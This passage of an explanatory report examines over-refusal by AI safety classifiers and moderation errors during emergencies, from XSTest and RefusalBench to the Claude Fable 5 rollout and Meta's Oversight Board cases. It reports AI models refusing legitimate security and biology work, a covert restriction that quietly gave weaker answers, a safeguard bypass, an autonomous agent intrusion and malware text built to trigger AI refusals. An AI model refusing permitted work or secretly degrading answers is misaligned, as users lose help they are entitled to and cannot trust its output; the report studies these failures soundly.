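Both tests are fixed, which limits their use in an emergency. XSB's prompts are about events that had already happened when it was written, and no fixed set can include an epidemic that hasn't started yet. Most of XSB's categories have only 25 harmless prompts, so a model that refuses none of them could still refuse one in ten similar questions. Published prompts also end up in training data. Lu and colleagues used all 250 harmless XSTest prompts to train their models, and a good XSTest score after such training is weak evidence about new questions. Testing an open model by itself also doesn't show how any classifiers that a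 company may have placed around its own chatbot behave.

A random sample of real prompts solves part of the problem. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) measures refusals on 100,000 English prompts from WildChat, a collection of logged conversations with chatbots. The new model, Beam, refused 2.3% of them and steered away from another 1.1%, while OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B refused 4.3%. With a sample this large, the sampling error in these rates is less than 0.2 percentage points. But some of the prompts may deserve a refusal, and the logs can't include prompts about emergencies that began after they were collected.

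These studies show that chatbots are more likely to refuse harmless questions when the subject is alarming. But none compares a chatbot's refusals before and after an event, so they can't show how much the refusal rate rises when such a subject becomes news. To measure that, a developer would have to start asking a chatbot a set of harmless questions before the event, keep asking the same chatbot the same questions afterwards, and add questions that name the event once it happens.

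### Classifiers that block harmless questions on purpose

Better training examples for the main model won't help if a separate classifier blocks the question. Some of these blocks come from the safety margin, which catches extra harmful requests and, according to Anthropic, also limits the damage when someone finds a way around the classifier.

Suppose a trick lowers the score of any request by 0.2. With a blocking threshold of 0.5, the trick lets through requests that would have scored up to 0.7, many of which may be dangerous. With a threshold of 0.2, it lets through only requests that would have scored up to 0.4, most of them harmless. Whether the lower threshold is justified depends on how much harm comes from refusing more harmless requests, compared with the harm from answering dangerous ones.

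The effect on researchers can be large. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in May 2026 on 141 prompts about protein design. The prompts came in sets of three that posed the same task for targets of increasing risk. One set asked for a protein that binds to a human receptor, a tuberculosis protein or a bacterial toxin. The models' refusal rates on the same prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others, but the test included only four Anthropic models, so the plausible range is wide, from 6 to 78 times.

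The researchers attribute this difference to Anthropic's whole system more than to the models themselves. In a smaller test, changing the models' general instructions moved refusal rates by at most 6.7 percentage points for Anthropic's models and by 27 to 87 points for the others. A separate classifier would produce this stability, but so would a model that refuses nearly everything, since its refusal rate has little room to vary.

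A model can refuse often without separating dangerous requests from harmless ones, so Weidener and colleagues also report Youden's *J*, the refusal rate on the riskiest prompts minus the rate on the harmless ones. A model that refuses everything scores 0. Grok 4.20 had the highest *J*, 0.787, although it ranked seventh by overall refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 was no better than earlier versions at detecting the risky prompts, and its *J* was 65% lower.

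*J* rewards a model for refusing to design a binder for a toxin, which is a weakness because such a binder could be the start of a treatment. The benchmark assigns prompts to its two riskier groups by the pathogen involved, so much legitimate research in an outbreak would fall into them.

### Claude Fable 5, June to September 2026

Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries to Claude Fable 5 when it released the model on 9 June 2026. Blocked requests went to an older model, Opus 4.8. The company's tests had found that Fable 5 could give help unavailable elsewhere to someone developing a biological weapon. Anthropic argued that misuse could be catastrophic, and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

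Anthropic reported in its launch announcement that the safeguards activated in less than 5% of sessions on average. The average can be this low even if the safeguards block nearly every session in one field. If 3% of sessions concerned biology and the classifier interrupted all of them and no others, the overall rate would be 3%.

InternetUA's *Блокує безпечні промпти. Кіберфахівці оцінили роботу ШІ-моделі Fable від Anthropic* (2026), drawing on a TechCrunch article, reports that security researchers objected within a day. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM X-Force complained that Fable rejected anything even loosely connected with cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche of the start-up Tolmo found that asking for secure code was enough to trigger the switch to the older model, but he thought it wiser to start strict and relax the limits later than to let attackers through.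 A letter from security leaders, quoted in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), called the guardrails a "source of humor in the cyber community on launch day".

A hidden restriction caused more anger. When Fable detected a request about building advanced AI models, it gave a deliberately weaker answer without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert, who called the practice "appalling". Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible.

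On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, after a report that researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic, weaker models could do everything the bypass had got Fable to do. The order barred access by foreign nationals, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It then trained a new cyber classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so programmers met more refusals even though their requests had not changed.

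On 7 August Anthropic announced that it had rewritten the biology classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Questions about symptoms and lab results would now usually get through, and healthcare professionals would get more help with clinical tasks. Before the change, users had reported blocks on harmless questions and sessions that stopped in the middle of a task, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered the fallback, so a scientist studying a new virus would get the weaker model, although a patient could ask Fable about the symptoms.

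The 85% reduction covers all biology fallbacks, including those that Anthropic still wanted. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 fallbacks at launch concerned dangerous or dual-use work and 900 were mistakes. If the new classifier produced 150 fallbacks and caught the same 100, mistakes would have fallen by 94%. If it produced 150 but caught only 50 of the 100, mistakes would have fallen by 89%, but it would miss half of what it was meant to catch. The total falls by 85% in both cases, so that figure alone can't distinguish them. Anthropic did check that the new version still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use material.

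Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5.1 With Lower Costs and Fewer False Positives* (2026). Anthropic reported a 60% reduction in cyber false positives. Part of the reduction came from a rule change. Users could now search for software vulnerabilities but not develop ways to exploit them, according to ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’*. SVA Consulting describes the same 60% as a fall in cyber interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which is a different measure. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for this more capable model but still expected fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch. Fable 5.1's safeguards remained more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5.

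### Refusals during a real intrusion

In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* attributes the attack to OpenAI models and describes it as accidental. The security team first sent a log of more than 17,000 actions to leading commercial models for analysis. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own hardware and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days.

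Hugging Face did not name the models that failed, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable. If so, these blocks may have been intended, because Anthropic warns that its classifiers may interrupt malware analysis, although its generally available models can help any user patch known flaws or sort security alerts. For the defenders, this was an over-refusal because the request was harmless. But a company that blocks malware analysis by design would not count it as an error, so its published error rate could be low even when incident responders get no help.

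After each refusal, an analyst has to go back to working manually, which Cisco Talos calls the "safety penalty". Some defenders avoid refusals by staying on older models. A security specialist named Krell told SC Media that he still used Opus 4.6 because newer models increasingly blocked legitimate analysis. Attackers can also exploit refusals. WWT's *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary* describes malware that contains text designed to make a defender's AI model refuse to examine it.

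### Events after the training data end

A model without live search whose training data end in 2025 has no record of the capture of Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's leader, in January 2026. Suppose a user asks it whether flights to Caracas are safe after the capture. The model's training data indicate that Maduro is still in power, so it may tell the user that the capture never happened, treat the question as hypothetical or warn about misinformation.

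Developers have good reason to want models to challenge false premises, because a chatbot that accepted every premise would explain the causes of an invented attack. But a model that has only its training data to go on may be unable to tell a surprising true event from a plausible rumour. Training it to reject more rumours may also make it reject more real news.

The missing knowledge can also cause an ordinary refusal. If a doctor asks how to protect staff from a newly named virus, the model may treat the outbreak as fiction, which people sometimes use to disguise harmful requests. The doctor's explanation could then make a refusal more likely, as the students' statements of authorization did.

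Standard over-refusal tests can easily miss a false denial, because the response is fluent and contains no refusal. The Beam report, for instance, sorts responses into refusals, pivots, clarifications and answers, and a confident statement that a real event never happened would probably count as an answer. Testers should therefore count false denials separately, using questions about real events that happened after the training data ends. They should also ask about invented events, since a model that never denies an event would otherwise get a perfect score.

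### Fallback, notices, verified access and search

Falling back to a weaker model works well when that model can answer the question adequately. Someone who asks Fable about a fever loses little if Opus answers. Fallback fails when the second model has similar safeguards, as Hugging Face's team apparently found when both Opus and Fable blocked its log. The older model's training data may also end earlier, so during an emergency the fallback could replace a refusal with an outdated answer or a false denial that the event happened.

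When a classifier blocks a harmless question, a visible notice lets the user know to rephrase it or switch to another model. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) recounts how Claude Code blocked a harmless question in April 2026 about the settings of git, a tool for tracking changes to code. The notice cited restrictions on cyber content and linked to a form for requesting an adjustment. Reports of such mistakes help the developer correct the classifier. An automated agent may be unable to rephrase the question or switch models, and may simply stop.

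Notices also show attackers what triggers the classifier. When Anthropic made its hidden restriction visible, it warned that visible safeguards are easier to work around and that keeping them robust would temporarily cause more false positives. Hacker News' *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* reproduces the statement.

Rewording prompts to avoid alarming words also has limits. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, automatic rewording raised the share of harmless prompts that Llama 3.1 answered from 91.6% to 98.7%, but it also raised the share of harmful prompts answered from 68.5% to 70.0%. Malware analysts can't remove the alarming parts of a log, because those parts are the evidence they need to examine.

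Verified access suits such professionals better. The company checks who they are in advance and relaxes the classifiers for their accounts, so they don't have to argue their case in each prompt. Arguing the case made refusals more common in the student competition. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has a tier called Defense Access for work such as incident response and malware analysis, and independent researchers can apply. Anthropic has a similar program for life scientists.

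How useful this is in an emergency depends on timing. WWT mentions applicants who were approved within a business day, which is quick for a planned project but slow during an intrusion. It advises companies to have at least one verified account before an incident. Hugging Face recommends keeping a capable model ready on the company's own hardware, which also keeps stolen passwords and attack data inside the company. Neither arrangement helps members of the public, who may ask most of the urgent questions in an epidemic and have no professional status to verify.

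Live search helps only when the model lacks knowledge. With a current news report, the model can confirm that Maduro was captured and answer the question about flights. The system has to search even when the training data seem to answer the question, so a developer might require a search for any question about current office-holders, conflicts or outbreaks. In the first hours the results may be sparse or wrong, and the model should then describe the event as unconfirmed instead of denying it. A separate classifier may never receive the search results, and no search runs if it blocks the nurse's question about sarin before the model starts to answer.

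## Wrongful removals and missed harm in emergencies since 2020

The best-documented errors during emergencies come from social media platforms. Most involve Meta, because the Oversight Board publishes its decisions on the company. Classifiers contributed to several of these errors. Others were caused by a human reviewer, a list of blocked hashtags or a security system, and in one case Meta has not said publicly what removed the posts. The remedy depends on the cause, since retraining a classifier does not prevent a reviewer's mistake.

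### COVID-19: automation without reviewers

In March 2020 the large platforms sent home many of the people who reviewed posts. According to Lawfare's *COVID-19 and Social Media Content Moderation*, many could not do the job from home because they lacked the equipment, the work raised privacy problems, and some would have had to watch disturbing material with children in the house. YouTube, Twitter and Facebook announced that they would rely more on automated systems and told users to expect more mistakes.

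The three companies took different precautions, according to a comparison by WITNESS (2020), a group that helps people use video to document human rights abuses. YouTube said it would not issue strikes, the penalties that count against an account, for videos removed without human review unless it was highly confident that they broke a rule. Twitter promised not to suspend anyone permanently on automated evidence alone. Facebook let users register their disagreement with a removal but said it probably would not look at the post again. This also made Facebook's errors harder to count, because reviewing fewer appeals leads to fewer reversals, however many removals were wrong.

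YouTube kept its appeals open, and its figures are the most useful from the period. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) reports that the company removed more videos in the second quarter of 2020, its first full quarter of relying more on automated moderation, than in any earlier quarter. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) gives the total as about 11 million, and TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* reports a 100% increase over the first quarter. The appeal counts and reinstatement shares below come from MyJoyOnline, and the first-quarter number of reinstated videos is calculated from them.

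| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Share of appealed videos reinstated | about 25% | about 50% |
| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | about 161,000 |

Removals and appeals both roughly doubled, so creators appealed about the same share of removals as before. But their appeals succeeded twice as often, so the number of reinstated videos rose almost fourfold. The higher success rate suggests that a larger share of YouTube's removals were wrong, although the company also put more staff on appeals, which may have let it process more of them within the quarter.

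Errors rose mainly because the emergency took away the people who used to check the automated decisions. YouTube wrote in its transparency report that, with few reviewers available, it had to choose between "potential under-enforcement or potential over-enforcement", and it chose the second. It also applied stricter automatic rules in areas such as child safety and violent extremism, where removals roughly tripled. New pandemic vocabulary probably played a small part, since about three quarters of all removals were for child safety, spam or nudity, which have little to do with a virus.

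In the week of the announcements, Facebook users complained that the company was deleting harmless posts about the pandemic as spam. WITNESS found several examples in half an hour, including an *Atlantic* article on social distancing, a *Vice* article on the risk of domestic abuse during lockdowns, and fundraisers for bar workers. The timing suggested that the absence of reviewers was the cause, but Facebook's vice-president for integrity, Guy Rosen, blamed a bug in the anti-spam software and said the company had fixed it. Gerrard (2020) called that explanation vague in *The COVID-19 Mental Health Content Moderation Conundrum*. The removals are well documented, but only Facebook's statement supports the bug explanation.

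There is much less evidence on missed harm in the same months. In May 2020, Gerrard feared that the remaining moderators would have no time for user reports, and that posts promoting eating disorders might not count as urgent. She also expected users to invent tags that the platforms had not yet blocked, such as "#proanaaa" in place of "#proana", a tag that promotes anorexia. YouTube's appeal figures can't test these predictions because they cover only content that was removed.

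Early in the pandemic, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued that platforms' new automated moderation should be temporary, transparent and easy to appeal. EFF (2026) concluded that automation had become "a permanent feature of how platforms govern speech online". The Oversight Board's finding that machines now make most moderation decisions supports this. But platforms were already moving that way before the pandemic. In 2018 Zuckerberg told the US Senate that, of the ISIS and Al Qaida content Facebook removed, AI had flagged 99% before any person saw it. EFF does not trace what happened to particular emergency measures, such as YouTube's stricter rules of spring 2020, so its review shows that automation lasted but not whether those measures did. In 2020 Lawfare had urged platforms to treat the shift to automation as a natural experiment, keep data on it and open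 the data to researchers. EFF found that many of the safeguards researchers and rights groups had asked for, including transparency, were still not fully in place.

### Arabic and Hebrew in May 2021

In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem grew into fighting between Israel and Hamas. Civil society groups wrote to Meta about restrictions on Palestinian speech, and about antisemitic posts and incitement that had stayed up. On the Oversight Board's recommendation, Meta commissioned an independent review from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR). BSR interviewed Meta's staff and people affected by the conflict, and examined internal data and individual decisions.

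BSR found both kinds of error in Arabic and Hebrew, but Meta wrongly removed more Arabic content per user and missed more harmful content in Hebrew. Meta also wrongly restricted some Israeli accounts and left up some incitement against Israelis and praise of Hamas.

One reason for the difference was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. A classifier can examine every post in its language, whether or not anyone reports it. Without one, the company depends much more on user reports. An invented example shows how having a classifier in only one language can by itself produce the pattern BSR found. Suppose people write 100,000 posts in each of two languages, 1,000 posts in each language are harmful, and the company removes every post that comes to its attention.

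| | With a classifier | User reports only |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful posts removed | 800 | 200 |
| Harmful posts missed | 200 | 800 |
| Harmless posts removed | 990 | 50 |

The classifier in the example has a respectable recall of 80% and false-positive rate of 1%, and speakers of the two languages behave identically. Yet one group has almost 20 times as many wrongful removals, while the other sees four times as much harmful content left up. This disparity can arise without anyone intending it and without the classifier being biased against anyone.

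BSR gave other reasons too. Meta's policies include legal obligations concerning designated terrorist organisations, which raised the rate at which its systems detected potentially violating posts in Arabic. Meta had also lost Hebrew-speaking employees and contractors in the weeks before the crisis. On peak days cases rose as much as tenfold, and Meta's staff said there were too few reviewers for Arabic or Hebrew. BSR did not estimate how much each factor contributed.

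BSR listed two other possible causes for Meta to investigate. The Arabic classifiers may have made more errors on Palestinian Arabic than on other dialects, and Meta may have sent posts to reviewers who did not understand the dialect. Later accounts that present the dialect problem as a finding of the review overstate what BSR concluded.

BSR did establish the cause of one error, which involved no classifier. The hashtag #AlAqsa refers to the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem, one of Islam's holiest sites, which Israeli police entered on 7 May. Someone working in Meta's outsourced services added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags while updating it from a US Treasury list that included an armed group, the Al Aqsa Brigade. Posts about the mosque then disappeared from search results. Users reported the block on 11 May, and Meta explained it the next day.

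Each wrongly removed post could leave a strike on the user's account, and strikes made the user's other posts harder to find. Meta cancelled the strike if the user appealed successfully, but users who never appealed kept theirs. Many people also complained that fewer users were seeing their posts. BSR identified three possible causes, which users could not have distinguished by looking at their view counts: these penalties, a temporary measure that reduced the reach of all repeatedly reshared content in the region, and a worldwide Instagram fault on 5 and 6 May.

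The data, individual cases and interviews all support the direction of BSR's main finding, but its size is unknown. Meta had no country-level estimate of how much content broke its rules, so BSR could not say how much Meta should have removed in each language. Comparing removals per user adjusts for the number of speakers but not for how much they posted or how often they broke the rules. Meta also had no measure of missed harm. BSR therefore warned that it used "over-enforcement" and "under-enforcement" to mean only that it had found instances of each.

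Sissons (2022), in *An Independent Due Diligence Exercise into Meta’s Human Rights Impact*, reported that Meta would implement 10 of the 21 recommendations in full and four in part. The company was still assessing whether six others were feasible, and it rejected one.

### Posts removed by reviewers and by unknown systems

Errors in the same region became prominent again after October 2023, when Meta lowered its removal thresholds. The Oversight Board established that Meta's automated systems removed the Al-Shifa Hospital video. The evidence doesn't support blaming a classifier in two sets of cases the Board decided later.

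The first set comes from Iran, where security forces killed and injured many protesters in January 2026 and the authorities cut off the internet. In February, two Instagram users posted videos of the dead and wounded. One user, a self-described journalist, showed a hospital in Tehran. The other showed morgues in Mashhad to help people find their relatives' bodies. Both captions warned viewers about the images, but Meta removed both videos.

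Meta acknowledged that both removals were wrong, according to the Oversight Board's *Graphic Videos From Iran* (2026). After the Board raised the appeals, Meta concluded that the captions showed that the posters intended to raise awareness, and that the bodies were in bags in a medical setting. It restored the videos behind a warning screen and limited them to adults. The Board does not identify what removed them, which may have been a classifier, a reviewer or a match in a media matching bank.

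Meta's rule may have contributed to the morgue video's removal, whichever system applied it. In an earlier case from Sudan, the Board had asked Meta to allow videos of dead bodies, behind a warning screen, when people share them to document abuses. Meta decided to keep removing such videos by default and to allow them when there is additional context, which its specialist teams assess after someone escalates a case. If a reviewer removed the morgue video at the first stage, they may have been following that default. Few posts reach the specialists, and usually late. The Board noted that much of the value of such footage lies in the first hours and days, so restoring it later repairs only part of the damage.

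The second set concerns a predictable surge in posts rather than an emergency. Many people post about anorexia and similar illnesses during Eating Disorders Awareness Week each year. During the week in 2023, one Instagram user posted a personal story of recovery. Another, a mental health professional, posted advice in 2025 on how to talk to people who look underweight. Meta removed the whole first post and one image from the second under its rule against promoting eating disorders.

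The Oversight Board's *Eating Disorder Awareness Posts* (2025) makes it possible to follow both posts through the system:

1. Meta's automated systems flagged the posts as potential violations and sent them to people.
2. Human reviewers decided that both broke the rule. The reviewer of the second post could see only the third of its images, which told readers not to guess anyone's clothing size.
3. Both users appealed, and a new reviewer found each post harmless.
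4. Meta sent each post to another reviewer, but the images failed to load in the review tool.
5. Meta upheld its original decisions.

The classifier's false positive only started a review. A person made each wrong decision, and a software fault then stopped Meta from correcting it. The second user meanwhile received a severe strike and could not broadcast live or post advertisements for 30 days. A better classifier might have prevented both errors, but so would a tool that showed the reviewer every image or a rule that the latest completed review prevails.

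It is doubtful that the surge itself caused the errors. The Board examined more than 18,000 posts and found that posts about eating disorders and recovery rose sharply during each awareness week, but it did not compare error rates inside and outside those weeks. Meta also flagged the first post in March 2025, more than two years after the surge in which it appeared. Meta answered none of the Board's 14 questions about the rule and its enforcement, so nobody outside the company knows why its systems flagged the posts or how often the review tool failed.

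The Board advised Meta to keep a calendar of such weeks and adjust its enforcement to them, for example by monitoring campaign hashtags and speeding up appeals. Meta said in *Eating Disorder Awareness Posts Bundle* (2025, updated January 2026) that regional experts already monitor events and may check how reviewers perform during them, and that a separate programme looks for patterns of false positives and traces their causes. Meta said this programme works the same way during awareness weeks as at other times, and it now considers the recommendation complete. It published no figures on whether the measures work.

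### The suspension of the No Kings account

On 17 October 2026 Instagram suspended the account of the No Kings Coalition, which organises protests against President Trump. The suspension began at about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time, during a day of nearly 3,000 events across the United States and less than three weeks before the midterm elections. The account was offline for about 90 minutes, and the organisers could not use it again until 5:33 p.m.

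Meta called the suspension an error the same day, but it gave two different explanations. Its spokesman Andy Stone first said that No Kings had triggered automated systems, which can happen to accounts that post, share or comment very often. The group replied that it had posted "only a handful of times" in the previous 24 hours (Legum, 2026, *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest*). On Sunday Stone gave the second explanation: a tool from Anthropic's Claude had been reading profiles, posts and hashtags in bursts, at about four times the normal rate, and a security system had flagged this as a bot. About an hour later an automated review found that the suspension was wrong (Business Standard, 2026, *Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension, says Meta*).

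Both explanations involve a system that monitors an account's behavior, not the meaning of its posts. If either is true, no safety classifier failed here. Meta did not say which Claude tool it meant, who was running it or what it was for, and no outsider has confirmed the explanation.

In a statement on 20 October, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) said that Meta's systems for preventing mistakes should have caught the error. They asked why No Kings was not in cross-check, a Meta programme that can require human review before the company acts against important civic accounts. Cross-check would fit this case because a reviewer could have recognised the account immediately. The co-chairs also called for automated tools that consider language and political context. Such tools would help with wrongly removed posts, but they would not have stopped a system that reacts to the speed of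 reading.

Some critics suspect a political motive. The advocacy group Common Cause accused Meta of censorship. Legum asked the company whether the Trump administration or its allies had contacted it about No Kings, and Meta did not answer that question. He also lists other recent errors that affected Trump's critics, including restrictions on the accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, before a runoff election. Meta blamed technical faults for those restrictions, while the Board's co-chairs described excessive enforcement of fraud rules against Lula's advertising accounts. These cases can't establish bias without a count of similar errors against Trump's supporters, which Meta does not publish. So far, it is established that an automated system wrongly suspended No Kings, but Meta's account of the trigger and the allegation of a political motive are unconfirmed.

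### An AI-made video of Haifa

Few cases of missed harm are as well documented as one fake video from the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. On 15 June, two days into the war, a Facebook page that claimed to be a news source posted an AI-generated video of ruined buildings and smoke, with the words "Live now" and the name of Haifa, an Israeli city then under missile attack. The page had 161,000 followers, and the video received more than 700,000 views. Several commenters pointed out that it was fake.

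The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* reports that Meta's misinformation classifier sent the video to outside fact-checkers on the day it appeared. The fact-checkers never reviewed it because Meta regularly flags more posts than they can check. Six users also reported the video, nine times in total, but Meta's automated systems did not prioritize those reports for human review.

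Meta's other ways of applying a warning label also failed. Meta could automatically label AI-made still images that carried the right metadata, but for video it relied on users to declare that they had used AI, and someone posing as a news outlet was unlikely to do so. Only Meta's in-house policy teams could apply its stronger "High Risk AI" label, and nobody referred the video to them. The news agency AFP had already rated a very similar TikTok video as false, but Meta copies such ratings only to identical or nearly identical posts. The Board suggested that the added text may have prevented a match.

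The share of harmful posts that such a system catches is a product:

system recall = share flagged × share of flags reviewed × share of reviews that are correct.

Suppose the classifier flags 90% of fake war videos, fact-checkers review 20% of the flagged ones, and they judge 90% of those correctly. The system then catches about 16% of the fakes. A perfect classifier would raise this only to 18%, while doubling the number of reviews would raise it to 32%. Lowering the classifier's threshold could make matters worse by adding more posts to a queue that is already too long.

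Meta had activated its Crisis Policy Protocol, a set of emergency measures, for both countries. It also designated the war a "Trending Event" to help fact-checkers find viral false claims. But the company told the Board that it kept its existing models and thresholds throughout. It had fact-checkers in Israel and the Philippines, where the person who posted the video lived, but none in Iran.

Meta removes misinformation only if it is likely to contribute directly to imminent violence or physical harm. The company and the Board agreed that this video did not meet that standard. Meta also defended its decision not to label the video, and its policy teams thought too much time had passed for a label to matter by the time they saw it. The Board ruled that Meta should have applied the "High Risk AI" label because the video could mislead the public about an ongoing attack.

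That label would not have reduced the video's distribution, except by showing a pop-up to users who tried to share it. A "false" rating from fact-checkers would have demoted the video. Some Board members therefore thought a label alone was too weak during a war. Weeks later, the Board still found several versions of the video and screenshots from it on Meta's platforms, all without labels.

Meta might also have detected the page from its conduct. When the Board asked who was behind it, Meta investigated and disabled three administrators' accounts for misrepresenting their identity, artificially inflating engagement or having links to a disabled account. This also removed the page and the video. Until then the page had been eligible to earn money through one of Meta's programmes.

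### Why public cases do not give error rates

All these errors became public because someone complained, and most people don't. Creators appealed against less than 3% of YouTube's removals in 2020. Let *a* be the share of removals that users appeal, *s* the share of those appeals that succeed, and *u* the share of the other removals that were also wrong. If the company decides appeals correctly, then

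share of removals that were wrong = *as* + (1 − *a*)*u*.

For YouTube in the second quarter of 2020, *a* was about 0.03 and *s* about 0.5, so the first term is about 1.5%. The second term depends almost entirely on *u*, which nobody outside YouTube knows. If *u* was zero, about 1.5% of the 11 million removals were wrong. If *u* was 10%, about 11% were wrong. If *u* was equal to *s*, meaning that removals nobody appealed were wrong as often as those people did appeal, about half were wrong.

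One reason to expect *u* to be lower than *s* is that spammers know they broke the rules and may not bother to appeal. But many people with a good case also stay silent. YouTube issued no strikes for many automated removals, which left creators with less reason to object, and 42% of the removed videos had no views. In a war or a blackout, the person who posted the evidence may not appeal because they are offline, in hiding or dead.

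The Oversight Board's cases go through further selection. A user must first exhaust Meta's own appeals, and the Board then picks a few cases, often to examine a subject it considers important. The Iran decision is of a type the Board issues only after Meta has admitted a mistake, so every such case involves an error. A run of these decisions about one country may reflect the Board's interests as much as Meta's performance, and an increase in their number from one year to the next does not show that errors have become more common.

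Missed harm is even less visible than wrongful removals. The person whose post is removed usually has a reason to complain, but a harmful post left up comes to light only if someone sees it, recognises it and reports it. The Haifa video reached the Board only because one of the six people who reported it kept appealing. Errors that only reduce a post's reach can go unnoticed by everyone. In 2021, for example, Meta did not tell users when it placed their posts lower in other people's feeds.

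Companies hold better data but publish little of it. The Board has repeatedly asked Meta to measure how often its reviewers are right, and to publish error rates for each rule by country and language. Meta replied to the first request that it already tracks removals and restorations. As the Board objected, this doesn't measure accuracy, because a company restores only the wrong removals it discovers. Meta answered the second request with a confidential summary. Measuring error rates requires checking a random sample of removed posts and another of posts left up.

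## Detecting a change in traffic and checking whether accuracy has fallen

People need hours or days to label a random sample of decisions, but an emergency can change a platform's traffic in minutes. Until the labels arrive, a company can watch signals that don't require them, such as the distribution of the classifier's scores. These signals can reveal a change within a few hundred messages, but they can't show that the classifier has become less accurate. A change in them is a reason to label a sample quickly, before anyone adjusts the classifier's threshold.

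When a war breaks out, the company usually hears about it from the news before any statistical alarm goes off. Monitoring still helps, because it can show which classifiers and languages the event has affected. It can also pick up changes that nobody announces, such as the spread of a new code word.

### What a company can watch without labels

Scores are the easiest signal to collect because every post already has one. If the share of posts scoring between 0.5 and 0.9 doubles overnight, something has changed. But new posts can get the same scores as old ones. Posts about a new disease might score 0.05, the same as the football posts they replace, and the distribution of scores would barely change.

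Embeddings can reveal that kind of change. An embedding is the list of numbers that a model uses to represent a text. Texts on similar subjects tend to have similar embeddings, so the posts about the disease would form a new cluster even though their scores were ordinary.

Counts of new words are cruder but easier to interpret. A program can compare the past hour's words with last month's and list those whose use has grown most, so a moderator can see what people are writing about. In the German newspaper comments from 2020, "corona" would have been near the top of such a list by spring. The list may miss an old word with a new meaning if people use the word about as often as before.

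The block rate is the share of messages that the system blocks or removes. It rises if the classifier starts to flag more harmless posts, but it doesn't measure missed harm, because a harmful post that gets through is counted with the harmless ones. In the earlier million-post example, the platform flags 28,800 posts on an ordinary day, a block rate of 2.88%. Suppose 10,000 extra posts then call for violence in new slang, and the classifier catches none of them. The number of missed harmful posts rises from 1,000 to 11,000, while the block rate falls slightly, to 2.85%.

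Comparing two classifiers can expose some of these misses. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) used 22 harmful prompts with added text that had caused a classifier based on DeBERTa, a small language model, to misclassify them. A monitor of the DeBERTa classifier's scores failed to detect these prompts in 38 of 40 runs. Llama Guard 3, which the added text did not target, gave 18 of the 22 prompts a score above 0.5. But two classifiers trained on similar old data may both miss a new slur, so agreement between them is weak evidence that they are right.

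### The largest gap between two sets of scores

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares two samples of scores, for example 200 from last week and the latest 200. For any value *x*, let *F*(*x*) be the share of scores in a sample that are at or below *x*. The KS statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

*D* = max over *x* of |*F*now(*x*) − *F*reference(*x*)|.

If 90% of last week's scores were at or below 0.3 and only 75% of the latest scores are, the gap at 0.3 is 0.15. If no other score has a larger gap, *D* is 0.15.

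Two samples from identical traffic also differ a little by chance. With samples of *n* and *m* scores, *D* exceeds the following critical value only about 5% of the time:

1.358 × √((*n* + *m*) / *nm*).

A gap of 0.15 is below the critical value for two samples of 100 (0.192) but above it for two samples of 200 (0.136), so it triggers an alarm only with the larger samples. With a million scores in each sample, the critical value is about 0.002, and almost any two days would differ by that much. A large platform therefore has to decide how big a gap matters, because relying on statistical significance alone would trigger an alarm almost every day.

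The test is also weak when the new material is a small part of the traffic. If a share *s* of the messages is new and the rest is unchanged, the true gap can't be larger than *s*, however unusual the new scores are. An event that accounts for 10% of posts produces a gap of at most 0.10, apart from chance variation. Testing each language separately helps because posts about a crisis in Myanmar, for example, might be 0.1% of a platform's traffic but more than half of its posts in Burmese.

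### Distances between embeddings

Embeddings have too many dimensions for a single cumulative distribution. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) instead compares how similar the messages are within and between the two samples. It needs only a kernel, a function *k* that gives the similarity of any two items, so it can also work directly on strings of text, as *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) points out. A common choice for embeddings gives 1 for identical ones and nearly 0 for distant ones. Then

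MMD² = (average *k* within the reference) + (average *k* within the current sample) − 2 × (average *k* between the samples).

If the traffic hasn't changed, all three averages are about the same and MMD² is close to zero. If the averages within the two samples are 0.60 and 0.62 but the average between the samples is 0.55, MMD² is 0.12.

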